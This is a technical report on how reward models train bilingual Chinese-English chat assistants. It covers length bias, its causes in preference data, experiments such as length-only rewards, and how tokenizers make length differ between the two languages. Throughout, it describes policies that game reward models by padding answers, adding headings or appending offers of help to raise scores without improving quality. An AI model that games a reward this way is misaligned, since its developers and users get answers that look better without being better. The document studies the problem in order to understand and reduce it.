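# Length bias and other reward hacking in Chinese-English chat reward models

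## How bilingual chat models are trained against a reward model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model learns from many such comparisons to score how good an answer is, and developers then train the chat model to give answers that score higher. Zhipu AI trained its ChatGLM assistant this way, as did Shanghai AI Laboratory with InternLM2, and both assistants work in Chinese and English. Developers use a reward model because people could not read every answer generated in training. But the reward model reproduces human judgment imperfectly, so a chat model can earn a higher score without answering better, for instance by writing more or adding headings.

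Chat models read and write text as tokens, chunks from a fixed vocabulary. In English, a common word is often one token, and a rare word is often split into several. In Chinese, a token is usually one character or a short run of characters. The model writes an answer one token at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step, and training changes these probabilities.

### Example answers and preference pairs

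*ChatGLM-RLHF* (Hou, Niu and colleagues, 2024) describes the pipeline behind ChatGLM. It begins with a model that has already learned to predict text from a very large corpus. The developers fine-tune that model on prompts paired with good answers to produce the supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model. The InternLM2 team used 10 million examples at this stage, according to the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024).

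An SFT model can follow instructions, but its answers are uneven. Improving it with more examples means paying people to write excellent ones, and judging answers is easier than writing them. At Zhipu, each annotator saw one prompt with two answers and chose the better one, weighing helpfulness and safety together. Under the guidelines, grammatical errors and unexpected mixing of Chinese and English made an answer less helpful. Each choice yields a preference pair, which consists of two answers to one prompt and a label that records the annotator's choice but not the reasons for it. Zhipu collected a little over 220,000 comparisons. InternLM used more than 2.4 million for InternLM2's reward model and describes them on the model's public card as a mixture of human annotation and AI synthesis.

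### The reward model and its loss

A reward model usually begins as a copy of the SFT model. The developers replace the final layer, which gives a probability for each token in the vocabulary, with a layer that has a single output. InternLM2's developers append a special marker to the end of the conversation and use the output at that position as the score. In an example on InternLM's model card, a user asks the assistant its name. A reply that gives the name and offers help scores 0.77, and "I have no idea" scores −2.22.

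Training adjusts the scores to agree with the annotators. For a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, the loss (the quantity that training makes smaller) is

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where r is the score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Statisticians know this as the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons, and σ of the gap is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers y_w. If the preferred answer scores one point higher, the prediction is 73% and the loss is 0.31. With equal scores the prediction is 50% and the loss 0.69. If the reward model has the pair the wrong way round by one point, the prediction drops to 27% and the loss climbs to 1.31, so mistakes pull hardest on the model's parameters. The two replies on InternLM's card are about three points apart, a predicted preference of 95%.

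The loss depends only on the difference between the two answers' scores, so scores of 5 and 4 give the same loss as scores of −2 and −3. Hou and colleagues pointed out that the loss therefore does not constrain the absolute values. In their data, typical scores varied widely between tasks, so a high score alone did not mean a good answer. To correct for this during policy training, they generated a reference answer to each prompt in advance and subtracted its score from the score of the policy's answer.

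The loss also does not depend on why an answer won. Suppose the winning answers in a batch of pairs are more accurate, more polite and more neatly laid out than the losing ones. A reward model can lower its loss by responding to any of these features, and politeness and layout are easier to detect than accuracy. Annotators also tend to favour longer answers, which is one cause of length bias, a scorer's tendency to rate a longer answer above a shorter one of the same quality.

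Hou and colleagues found that their 32-billion-parameter reward model gave the higher score to the human-preferred answer in 65% of comparisons with carefully checked labels, and their 6-billion-parameter model did so in 59%. Random guessing would get 50%. Some of the misses are presumably close calls on which people would also disagree. Policy training adjusts the chat model to earn higher scores, without making the scores agree better with human judgment.

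### Training the policy

The chat model in training is called the policy. It starts as a copy of the SFT model, and developers can move it toward higher reward in several ways.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the older standard. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a small update makes the better-than-expected answers more probable. A further model, the critic, estimates what to expect. Because the reward is only an approximation of human preference, developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the SFT model, and the policy maximises

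r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) )

Here π(y|x) is the probability the policy gives answer y, π₀(y|x) is the SFT model's probability for it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over the policy's own answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. InternLM2's developers set β to 0.01.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) does not use a reward model to score answers during training. It uses the pairwise loss from the previous section but replaces the reward model's score with β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), so the policy learns directly from the pairs to make preferred answers more probable and rejected ones less probable. Zhipu's team still used a reward model's scores to choose which answers to pair, so errors in the reward model could still reach the policy through the data.

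Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, drops the critic. *A Brief Overview* (2026), a survey of a related training method, explains that the policy writes a group of answers to each prompt and the algorithm compares each reward with the others in the group. It subtracts the group's mean from each reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. Alibaba used GRPO for the reasoning stage in the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), and Zhipu used it with groups of 32 answers for the reasoning stage in *GLM-5* (2026). Dividing by the standard deviation can magnify small differences. If four answers score 2.0, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.1, their adjusted rewards are about −1, −1, +1 and +1, as large as if the scores had been a full point apart. When the answers in a group are about equally good, any small preference remaining in the scores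 therefore becomes the whole training signal.

In best-of-N selection, the policy generates N answers to a prompt and the system keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. The sample code on InternLM's model card does this with ten answers. XTuner's *Reward Model 介绍*, a Chinese-language guide in a training toolkit, lists best-of-N as a main use for reward models, alongside PPO and the construction of DPO data. Selection alone doesn't train the policy, but developers can also fine-tune the policy on the selected answers, which transfers the reward model's preferences to it.

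### Scalar scorers, generative scorers and judges

The reward model described so far is a scalar reward model, which outputs a single number for each answer. A generative reward model writes a critique or comparison before giving its verdict, so some of the reasoning behind the grade is visible. For general chat, GLM-5's developers combined fixed rules with conventional and generative reward models. They described conventional models as efficient and low in variance but easier to exploit through superficial patterns, and generative models as more robust but noisier. They reported no hacking rates with this comparison, so it reflects one team's experience.

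DeepSeek has moved further in the same direction. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a reward model trained on preference data that included the reasoning leading to each reward, to reduce hacking on certain tasks. By *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company had given up scalar reward models. For tasks with no simple check, the policy itself now grades answers against rubrics (written lists of criteria), and reinforcement learning improves its grading and answering jointly. Much of the detailed public work on length bias concerns scalar models from around 2024, so its findings may not fully apply to this newer method.

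An LLM judge is a language model that grades or compares answers in an evaluation. Hou and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 grade answers from 1 to 10 on AlignBench, a set of 683 open-ended Chinese questions. A judge can also supply the reward in training. One baseline in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) was a policy whose only reward was a judge's 1-to-10 rating, rescaled to between 0 and 1. A judge used this way acts as a reward model, and training will exploit its preferences just as readily.

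### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without making the improvement that developers wanted it to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Early in training, higher scores mostly go with better answers. As optimization continues, the policy produces kinds of answers that were rare in the reward model's training data, and their scores depend increasingly on surface features. Some researchers use the term only when true quality falls, but the wider sense also includes harmless-looking padding.

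A small error in the reward model can greatly change the policy's behaviour, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose that answers ending with an offer of further help won slightly more comparisons than they deserved, and that the reward model adds 0.1 points for such an ending. Between two otherwise identical answers, it predicts a 52.5% preference for the one with the offer, an error too small for an ordinary accuracy test to reveal. Suppose also that the SFT model ends 1% of its answers this way and that β is 0.01, as in InternLM2. The policy that maximises reward minus penalty multiplies the SFT model's odds of this ending by e^(0.1/0.01), or about 22,000. It therefore makes the offer in more than 99% of its answers, which raises the average score by almost 0.1 without making any answer more useful.

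Training stops well short of that mathematical optimum in practice, but it pushes the model in the same direction on every prompt. An offer of help fits any question, whereas a more accurate answer takes different knowledge each time. The KL penalty does little to prevent the habit, because a dozen extra tokens add little to the penalty compared with the reward they bring. GLM-5's developers reported a broadly similar drift. They observed that optimising on purely model-generated answers tends to produce text that is "often verbose, formulaic", and they added answers by expert human writers to counter this.

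### One scorer for two languages

InternLM trained a single reward model on both English and Chinese preference data. The pairwise loss compares answers to the same prompt, which are normally in the same language, so training seldom compares a Chinese answer with an English one. The loss therefore does little to keep Chinese and English scores at the same level, or to make the reward for a given feature equally large in both languages. A difference in level does limited harm, since GRPO and Zhipu's use of reference answers both subtract it out. But a difference in how much headings raise the score, for example, remains after the subtraction, and the policy may then learn to add headings in one language and not in the other.

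Annotators may also work mainly in one language. Hou and colleagues concentrated on Chinese and ran their human evaluation on 400 Chinese instructions. Annotators comparing answers in a second language they read less easily might rely on features visible at a glance, such as length and layout. This is only a plausible risk, because the team did not report accuracy separately for Chinese and English.

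The public data leans heavily toward English. *mR3* (2025), which presents a family of multilingual reward models, uses a release of about 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. English accounts for 52% of the votes and Chinese for 5%, less than Polish or Russian. *CHEEMS* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes the existing Chinese datasets as mostly small or limited to particular domains, and finds that leading reward models are less accurate on Chinese answers.

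Some of the Chinese data is also poor. *COIG-P* (2025), which introduces a newer Chinese preference dataset, reports that training a chat model on an earlier dataset built from the question-and-answer site Zhihu lowered its overall score on Chinese tasks from 4.96 to 4.75. Training it on another earlier dataset instead lowered the score to 3.54. A reward model that Wen and colleagues trained on Zhihu data agreed with human readers less than half the time. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, the best English dataset also produced a reward model that judged Chinese answers more accurately than the one trained on the best Chinese dataset, 76.8% against 72.8% on prompts from open datasets. A developer without private data therefore has good reason to train a bilingual reward model largely on English comparisons, and any bias in those comparisons may carry over into Chinese.

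Most of what outsiders know about these systems comes from the developers. Their technical reports cover an entire model and may devote only a few paragraphs to the reward, as *GLM-5* and *DeepSeek-V4* do, while a paper like *ChatGLM-RLHF* describes one pipeline in detail. Model cards and software guides provide practical details, and researchers at universities and companies contribute datasets, benchmarks and surveys. Developers keep most of their own preference data private. Zhipu measured its reward model on an internal test set, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the 65% figure or break it down by Chinese and English.

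## What length bias is and where it comes from

A reward model has length bias if an answer's length changes its score while its quality stays the same. The bias usually favours long answers, but a model that gives a good answer a lower score for being long is biased too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) sets a similar standard. It expects length to make no difference to the reward between equally correct answers, but doesn't expect a reward model to ignore length altogether.

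A simplified formula separates the bias from a mere correlation. Suppose the score of an answer y to a prompt x is

r(x, y) = q(x, y) + b · ℓ(y)

where q is the part that reflects quality, ℓ is the length in tokens and b is the length bias. No real reward model splits this neatly. But scores can rise with length even when b is zero, because longer answers may have a higher q. A plot of scores against lengths therefore cannot establish a bias by itself.

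### Fuller answers, verbosity and long reasoning

Readers often have good reason to choose a longer answer, because it contains more. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) treated quality as the sum of desirability and information mass. Desirability covers matters such as correctness and consistency and does not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, and it usually grows with length. They used GPT-4 to judge altered answers against ordinary ones. Answers pasted three times over lost more often than they won, while more detailed answers won more often than ordinary ones and concise answers won less often. GPT-4 evidently did not reward length alone, although blatant repetition is easier to spot than most padding.

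Length bias in a reward model is distinct from verbosity in a policy's writing. A policy may be verbose because its SFT examples were verbose, even if the reward model is unbiased. A biased reward model affects users only when someone trains a policy on it or uses it to select answers.

Reasoning models also write a great deal before they answer. In training on mathematics and code, the reward often comes from a program that checks the result. Wang and colleagues point out that such a program ignores the steps that led there. Longer reasoning then raises the reward only when it produces more correct results, so the reward is not biased towards length, though the extra reasoning may waste computing time.

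### Four test cases

One sample prompt in Hou and colleagues' account of ChatGLM is a request for a three-day itinerary in Beijing on a budget of under 5,000. A reward model should score a full plan higher than a short reply that only names six sights, because the short reply leaves out the days and the costs. To check for length bias, a tester could compare the scores of the full plan with and without an added paragraph on Beijing's long history. The paragraph doesn't help the traveller with the schedule or budget, so any rise in the score is length bias.

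The definition of length bias depends on a view of quality. For example, "Yes" is a complete answer to "Is 2028 a leap year?", and three paragraphs on calendar reform are clearly too much. But some people would value a short reason (2028 is divisible by 4), and others would find it unnecessary. Two teams that disagree about whether to include the reason will measure different biases in the same reward model.

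A summary at the end of a correct answer can help if the answer runs several pages, but after four sentences it only repeats them. Fein and colleagues tested a similar kind of padding on school mathematics problems. They had a language model stretch correct solutions from an average of 171 words to an average of 477. By their standard, an unbiased reward model should rank the long version above a wrong solution as often as it ranks the short version above one. One could argue that the long version should score slightly lower because padding takes longer to read, but not so low that it ranks below a wrong solution.

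In the last case, the longer answer contains one more useful fact. For example, a user asks how long to boil an egg, and the longer answer adds that eggs take longer at high altitude. This answer is better and should score higher, but the increase may still be too large. A third answer, which replaces the fact with an equally long but useless sentence, helps show how much of the increase comes from length. Suppose the short answer scores 1.0, the one with filler 1.2 and the one with the fact 1.5. Length then accounts for 0.2 of the increase and the fact for 0.3. If the filler makes the answer slightly worse, the true effect of length is a little more than 0.2.

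### Causes in the preference data

Hou and colleagues describe annotators' preference for long, well-structured answers as a bias in preference data. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) re-analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people had given to chatbot answers on a scale of 1 to 100. Among answers to the same prompt, after adjustment for which model wrote them, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.56 more points. This was the strongest association among the twelve features they measured, compared with 1.93 points for lists and headings. Raters also perceived longer answers as more factual. Arena, the organisation behind Chatbot Arena, also found that length was the dominant style factor in its visitors' votes. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French arena, points out that the earlier arena work could not determine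 whether style was a bias or a sign of quality.

Experiments with planted errors give a clearer answer. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had GPT-4 write answers of about 50 or 100 words to 40 general questions, some with deliberate mistakes. Crowd workers and experts compared the answers, and the researchers converted their choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Among crowd workers, long answers with several major factual errors scored 1025 and short, correct ones scored 970, which gives the wrong answer a 58% chance of winning. Experts reversed the order, 892 against 1029, which gives the correct answer a 69% chance. The crowd workers apparently did little fact-checking and may have mistaken length for thoroughness. The experts judged only 200 comparisons, and they too preferred the long version when both answers were correct. Some of that preference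 is probably justified, since 100 words leave room for more advice.

Annotators' preference for longer answers has limits. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) reports that annotators preferred longer answers only until repetition became a problem. In the multilingual comparisons of *PARIKSHA* (2024), both people and AI judges slightly favoured the longer answer, people somewhat more so, but this preference weakened when the answers differed by more than 100 words. *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023) examined the written justifications in WebGPT, a dataset of human comparisons between answers to open questions. Crowd annotators cited conciseness far more often than experts did, while experts put more weight on completeness. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the longer answer still won 55.7% of the WebGPT comparisons.

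Longer answers also win because many of them are better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one model produce legal work at three levels of quality. In 99.3% of the pairs that lawyers compared, the better document was also the longer one. A reward model trained on the intended ranking of those pairs could seem competent after learning only to prefer length. Yang and colleagues then had the model rewrite the weaker documents to be longer than the excellent ones. The lawyers' preference for the excellent documents fell from 70.3% to 43.7%. Length may have swayed the lawyers all along, or the longer rewrites may have contained more substance, and the researchers leave both explanations open. The link between length and quality is weaker in other fields. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) found that the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer, but often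 no better on the criteria that matter for safety.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) explains that more data of the same kind does not solve length bias because many reward functions fit the same comparisons equally well. Some of these functions reward length itself, while others reward what longer answers tend to contain.

Another cause is the mix of models that write the answers. Hou and colleagues used various chat models to get a diverse set of answers. If one model is both more accurate and wordier than the rest, annotators who care only about accuracy will still produce pairs in which the longer answer usually wins. During policy training, every answer comes from the same model, so length no longer indicates a better model, but the reward model still gives points for it. Differences between models cannot be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues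 adjusted for them and still found the 5.56-point association. When participants later compared two answers from the same model, the association shrank to 1.84 points, though those comparisons came from a later stage of the conversation and may differ in other ways.

Synthetic data can produce the same pattern without any human preference for length. In RLCD, one of the datasets Singhal and colleagues examined, a language model wrote the preferred answer under one prompt and the rejected answer under a less favourable one, such as an instruction to be unhelpful. The preferred answer was longer in 63.1% of pairs, a higher share than in the human-labelled WebGPT data.

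### How training amplifies a small slope

Reward models can exaggerate the length bias in their training data. Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt and found an average correlation of 0.72 between length and the WebGPT reward model's score, although the longer answer had won only 55.7% of the training comparisons. They also tracked individual training pairs over time. The model's confidence stayed low on most of them, and where it was high, whether the model was right or wrong, it mostly scored the longer answer higher.

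Policy training then amplifies the bias, just as it spread the closing offers of help in the earlier example. Suppose that quality is unrelated to length and that the SFT model's answer lengths follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s. The policy that maximizes reward minus the KL penalty then writes answers that are longer by b·s²/β on average. With a bias b of only 0.1 points per 100 tokens, s = 80 tokens and a KL coefficient β of 0.04, the average answer grows by 160 tokens, say from 250 to 410.

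### The length-only experiment of 2023

Earlier researchers had noticed that answers grew longer during RLHF but largely dismissed this as a side effect of PPO. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on WebGPT, RLCD and Stack, a set of technical questions whose preference labels come from readers' upvotes. AlpacaFarm's simulated annotators, which are built on OpenAI's models, then compared each trained policy with the SFT model on 500 prompts per dataset.

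To see whether the reward had risen for reasons other than length, they sorted the answers into bands of 20 tokens and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT only 2% of the gain remained, so nearly all of it came from writing longer answers. Then they replaced the reward model with a formula that takes no account of what an answer contains:

1 − |ℓ/L − 1|

Here L is a target length, which is 156 tokens for WebGPT. An answer of exactly that length scores 1, and an answer half as long scores 0.5.

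| Results from Singhal and colleagues | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before standard PPO (tokens) | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after standard PPO (tokens) | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Wins against the SFT model, standard PPO | 58% | 58% | 63% |
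| Wins against the SFT model, length-only PPO | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The length-only policies did about as well as those trained on a learned reward model. This suggests that the learned reward models added little beyond a preference for length, but there are two reasons for doubt. The researchers acknowledged that the simulated annotators may have favoured length themselves. Training on length also changed more than the length of the answers. On WebGPT, the length-only policy won 56% of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens. When Singhal and colleagues instead picked the longest of eight SFT answers, those averaged 141 tokens but won only 48% of the time. The researchers suspected that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive filler, so the policy had to lengthen its answers with more description. Without the penalty, its win rate on WebGPT dropped to 53%.

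Later work makes the result look less general. Fein and colleagues found that several recent reward models penalise padding, after their developers curated the training data to counter a preference for long answers. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) reports that in preliminary experiments, policies did not exploit length with every model and dataset. Evaluation has also changed. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a statistical correction that estimates which answer a judge would have preferred if both had been the same length, and this raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. Singhal and colleagues' numbers therefore describe small models and weak reward models from 2023 and should not be taken as typical of current systems.

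### The case for keeping some influence of length

Bu and colleagues at Du Xiaoman, a Chinese financial technology company, object to removing the influence of length altogether because people want different lengths for different prompts. Someone who asks for an explanation suitable for a five-year-old usually welcomes detail, while someone who asks what makes garlic spicy wants a direct answer. A method that suppresses length equally for every prompt discards a real preference, so the reward model should agree with people's judgments less often.

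Their results on WebGPT fit this prediction. An ordinary reward model matched the human choice in 62.2% of pairs. That rate fell to 59.1% after length balancing and to 57.9% with Odin, which learns separate scores for length and quality and discards the length score. Their own method, which lets the weight on length vary with the prompt, reached 63.2%. They also divided the pairs into "length-sensitive" and "length-neutral". Balancing raised the error rate from 19% to 44% on the length-sensitive pairs and lowered it from 64% to 37% on the length-neutral pairs.

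This division is weak because it depends on which answer won rather than on the kind of answer each prompt called for. A pair was labelled length-neutral if the shorter answer had won and length-sensitive otherwise. A scorer that always picked the longer answer would therefore make almost no errors on the length-sensitive pairs and get every length-neutral pair wrong. Any method that weakens a preference for length will tend to do worse on length-sensitive pairs and better on length-neutral ones, whether or not the preference was justified.

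A similar reply applies to the fall in overall accuracy, because the annotators who produced the test labels may share the bias. Suppose annotators chose the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs of equally good answers. A scorer that always prefers the longer answer would agree with them 60 times, and an unbiased scorer about 50 times, so successfully removing the bias would lower measured accuracy. Wu and Aji's crowd workers rated long answers full of errors above short correct ones, so biased labels are a real possibility. A reward model that learns a different length preference for each type of prompt from such labels may only learn which types made annotators most easily impressed by length.

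But there is good independent evidence that people's preferred length varies. Chen and colleagues found that length counted for more when the prompt was long or the topic controversial, and for less with people who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations. The policies that Bu and colleagues trained also provide some evidence. With GPT-4o as the judge, the policy from their adaptive reward model won 37% of comparisons against the policy from the ordinary reward model and lost 28%, although its answers were shorter (228 tokens on average against 261). A bias toward length in the judge would not explain that result. The policy trained after length balancing averaged only 125 tokens and lost 45% to 25%, and such a bias could explain part of that loss.

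The evidence favours adapting length to the prompt, but it does not show how much of the lost accuracy was worth keeping. To find out, researchers would need labels from people who check the facts, as Wu and Aji's experts did, and would need to sort prompts by the answer length they call for before knowing which answer won.

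## Measuring length in Chinese and English text

The length bias formula in the previous section measures length in tokens, so the size of b depends on how much text a token covers. An English token averages about four and a half characters, and a Chinese token fewer than two. An English answer is nearly three times as long as its Chinese translation in characters, but the two may be about equal in tokens. "Twice as long" is therefore clear within one language, but depends on the unit when comparing English with Chinese.

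### Characters, words, bytes and tokens

Characters are the easiest unit to count, but one character usually conveys more meaning in Chinese than in English. A Chinese character usually stands for a morpheme, the smallest piece of language that has a meaning, while a single English letter rarely means anything. The Chinese word 电脑 (computer), for example, joins the characters for "electric" and "brain".

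Words are harder to count because Chinese writers put no spaces between them. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) points out that tokens per space-delimited word, the usual statistic for tokenizers, is undefined for Chinese. Programs called segmenters can divide the text into words, but they follow different rules. The name 中华人民共和国 (People's Republic of China) is one word under some rules and three under others. *Beyond Fertility* (2025) gives 2.40 tokens per Chinese word for Qwen's tokenizer. At about 1.5 characters per token, those words would average 3.6 characters, although most Chinese words have one or two. In *TokSuite* (2025), four of the 14 tokenizers needed fewer than 1.3 tokens per Chinese word. In *Tokka-Bench*, Gubler (2026) instead counts each Chinese character as a unit and warns against comparing the result with English figures per word.

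Bytes measure how much storage a text takes up. The standard encoding, UTF-8, uses one byte for an English letter and three for a common Chinese character. *A Bit of a Problem* (2024) explains that Mandarin also needs fewer characters for the same content. The two effects roughly cancel, so bytes are a fairer measure of length than the difference in bytes per character suggests.

Tokens depend on the text developers used to build the tokenizer. Qwen's *Key Concepts* describes the usual procedure, byte pair encoding, which starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. Qwen2.5's vocabulary reaches 151,643 entries this way. In an example from Alibaba Cloud, the common word 你好 (hello) is one token, while 通义千问, Qwen's Chinese name, takes four.

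### One answer in two languages

Suppose a user asks where the cat sat. The online tutorial *Chapter 2 · Tokenization* gives the answer's token counts in Chinese and English under Qwen3.5's tokenizer. The other counts below come directly from the text.

| Unit | The cat sat on the mat | 猫坐在垫子上 | Chinese ÷ English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters, including spaces | 22 | 6 | 0.27 |
| Words | 6 | 5 | 0.83 |
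| Tokens | 6 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Bytes | 22 | 18 | 0.82 |

The Chinese count of five words treats 坐 (sit) and 在 (at) as separate words, and a segmenter that joined them would count four. Chinese has no word for "the", which accounts for two of the English sentence's six tokens. This ratio doesn't apply to longer answers because they contain names, figures and technical terms.

### Conversion figures and their tokenizers

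Developers publish rough character-to-token ratios for estimating costs. For Qwen2.5's tokenizer, Qwen gives 3 to 4 English characters or 1.5 to 1.8 Chinese characters per token. DeepSeek's *Token & Token Usage* gives 0.3 tokens per English character and 0.6 per Chinese character, or about 3.3 and 1.7 characters per token, without specifying a model version. StepFun's *Pricing Overview* gives 1.6 Chinese characters per token.

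Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Counting and Min-Cost Encoding for Tokenization in Large Language Models*, measured the rates on samples of 10,000 documents for each type of text. In their measurements, o200k_base, an OpenAI tokenizer, produces 30% more tokens on Chinese text than the tokenizer of Qwen3.5 and its successors, and slightly fewer on English text. The sample code in Qwen Cloud's guide *Token counting* loads o200k_base as the Qwen tokenizer, so a developer who copied it would make Chinese answers look about a third longer, relative to English ones, than they are in the model's own tokens.

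Testing whether a Chinese answer takes more tokens than its English translation requires parallel text. Characters per token is not enough, because the two versions have different numbers of characters. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) compares 997 professionally translated sentences and finds that the Chinese versions need 1.26 times as many tokens as the English under GPT-4o's tokenizer (o200k_base) and 1.89 times as many under GPT-4's (cl100k_base). *Chinese Language Is Not More Efficient Than English in Vibe Coding* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 software bug reports and finds Chinese-to-English token ratios of 1.15 for GPT-4's tokenizer, 1.03 for Qwen2's and 0.92 for ChatGLM3's. GPT-4's ratio is probably lower in this comparison because bug reports contain code, which is the same in both versions.

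Combining the two kinds of measurement gives a rough estimate for newer tokenizers. On Shi and colleagues' samples, Qwen3.5's tokenizer uses 23% fewer tokens than GPT-4o's for Chinese and 4% more for English. Adjusting GPT-4o's Chinese-to-English ratio of 1.26 by these amounts gives about 0.93 for Qwen3.5. The same calculation for GPT-4's tokenizer gives 1.87, close to the measured 1.89, so the method seems sound.

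| Tokenizer | Characters per token, English web text | Characters per token, Chinese text | Chinese tokens per English token, same content |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.63 | 0.87 | 1.89 |
| GPT-4o | 4.70 | 1.31 | 1.26 |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 4.55 | 1.55 | 1.03 (estimate) |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 4.64 | 1.70 | 0.96 (estimate) |
| MiniMax-M2.5 and M3 | 4.75 | 1.76 | 0.95 (estimate) |
| Qwen3.5, 3.6 and 3.8 | 4.50 | 1.70 | 0.93 (estimate) |

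The choice of text can shift these figures by about a tenth. On another collection of Chinese web pages, the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) gives 1.45 characters per token for Qwen3 and 1.47 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS, whose tokenizer is a close variant of GPT-4o's. That reverses their order in Shi and colleagues' results.

### A threshold, a budget and a penalty

In a hypothetical example, an English answer has 450 tokens, including a 50-token closing summary, and is compared with a faithful Chinese translation. The developer treats two answers as different in length if they are at least 50 tokens apart, sets a budget of 500 tokens, and separately tries a penalty of 0.1 points per 100 tokens. The Chinese columns apply the ratios above.

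| | English | Chinese, Qwen3.5 tokenizer | Chinese, GPT-4o tokenizer | Chinese, GPT-4 tokenizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens in the summary | 50 | 46 | 63 | 95 |
| Tokens in the whole answer | 450 | 418 | 567 | 851 |
| Tokens over the budget | 0 | 0 | 67 | 351 |
| Penalty in points | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.85 |

Under GPT-4's tokenizer, the Chinese answer loses 0.4 points more than the English one for the same content. Training with that penalty would give a policy more incentive to omit content in Chinese than in English. Under Qwen3.5's tokenizer the difference is only 0.03 points, although removing the summary now falls just short of the 50-token threshold in Chinese. Ordinary prose therefore has almost the same raw token count in both languages under recent tokenizers from Chinese developers, but this depends on their vocabularies and doesn't hold for tokenizers in general.

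Both Zhipu and Moonshot have measured length in tokens. Hou and colleagues grouped ChatGLM's preference pairs by length difference in tokens, and Moonshot set token budgets when it trained Kimi K2. Gubler measured Kimi K2's tokenizer at 0.67 tokens per Chinese character, so a budget of 500 tokens would hold about 750 Chinese characters.

### Mixed languages, code and symbols

Many Chinese answers contain English product names and technical terms, so neither a word count nor a character count suits the whole text. Baidu's AI platform Qianfan offers a local estimate that adds the number of Chinese characters to 1.3 times the number of English words. Since an English word corresponds to about two Chinese characters in translation, the same content measures roughly 50% longer in Chinese by this formula. A length penalty based on such a count could encourage language mixing, because replacing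 a Chinese phrase with an English term would often lower the measured length.

Code takes more tokens than prose of the same length. Under Qwen3.5's tokenizer, Shi and colleagues found 2.98 characters per token for code, so a 300-character block uses about 100 tokens, compared with 67 for English prose. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that for most models, essays and code have nearly ten times as many characters per token as emoji. Counting code separately from the surrounding text avoids part of the problem, but it can miss padding inside the code, such as needless comments.

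Markdown marks bold text with two asterisks on each side. These four asterisks double the character count of the heading 注意事项 ("points to note") but add 29% to that of the English phrase. Readers don't see markup once the text is displayed, so removing it before counting gives the visible length, but this hides some of the growth in formatting.

Punctuation and numbers cause smaller distortions. A Chinese full stop takes three bytes, compared with one for an English full stop. Qwen3.5's tokenizer splits 1,000,000 into nine tokens, one for each digit and comma. Chinese writers often write the same number as 100万, which has four characters.

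### Following a length limit

In Chinese, a request for a 500字 answer usually means 500 characters, and 字数 is the ordinary term for a text's length in characters, as in DeepSeek's Chinese documentation page *Token 用量计算*. *The African Language Tax* (2026) gives 1.22 tokens per English word for GPT-4o's tokenizer. Multiplying this by the 1.26 Chinese tokens per English token and the 1.31 characters per Chinese token gives about two Chinese characters per English word. A 500字 answer can therefore say about as much as 250 English words, and a grader who translates 字 as "word" would allow twice the intended length.

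Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LIFEBench*, tested how well 26 models follow such limits. They took 360 tasks, half in each language, and combined each with ten limits from 16 to 8,192 and three instructions: write exactly this much, at most this much or at least this much. They counted words in English and characters in Chinese. For exact limits, they first calculated the relative deviation

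d = (actual length − limit) / limit

The score is 100·e^(5d) for an answer that is too short and 100·e^(−2d) for one that is too long. An answer 20% too short scores 37, while one 20% too long scores 67. Short answers lose more points because a user can cut extra text more easily than supply what is missing.

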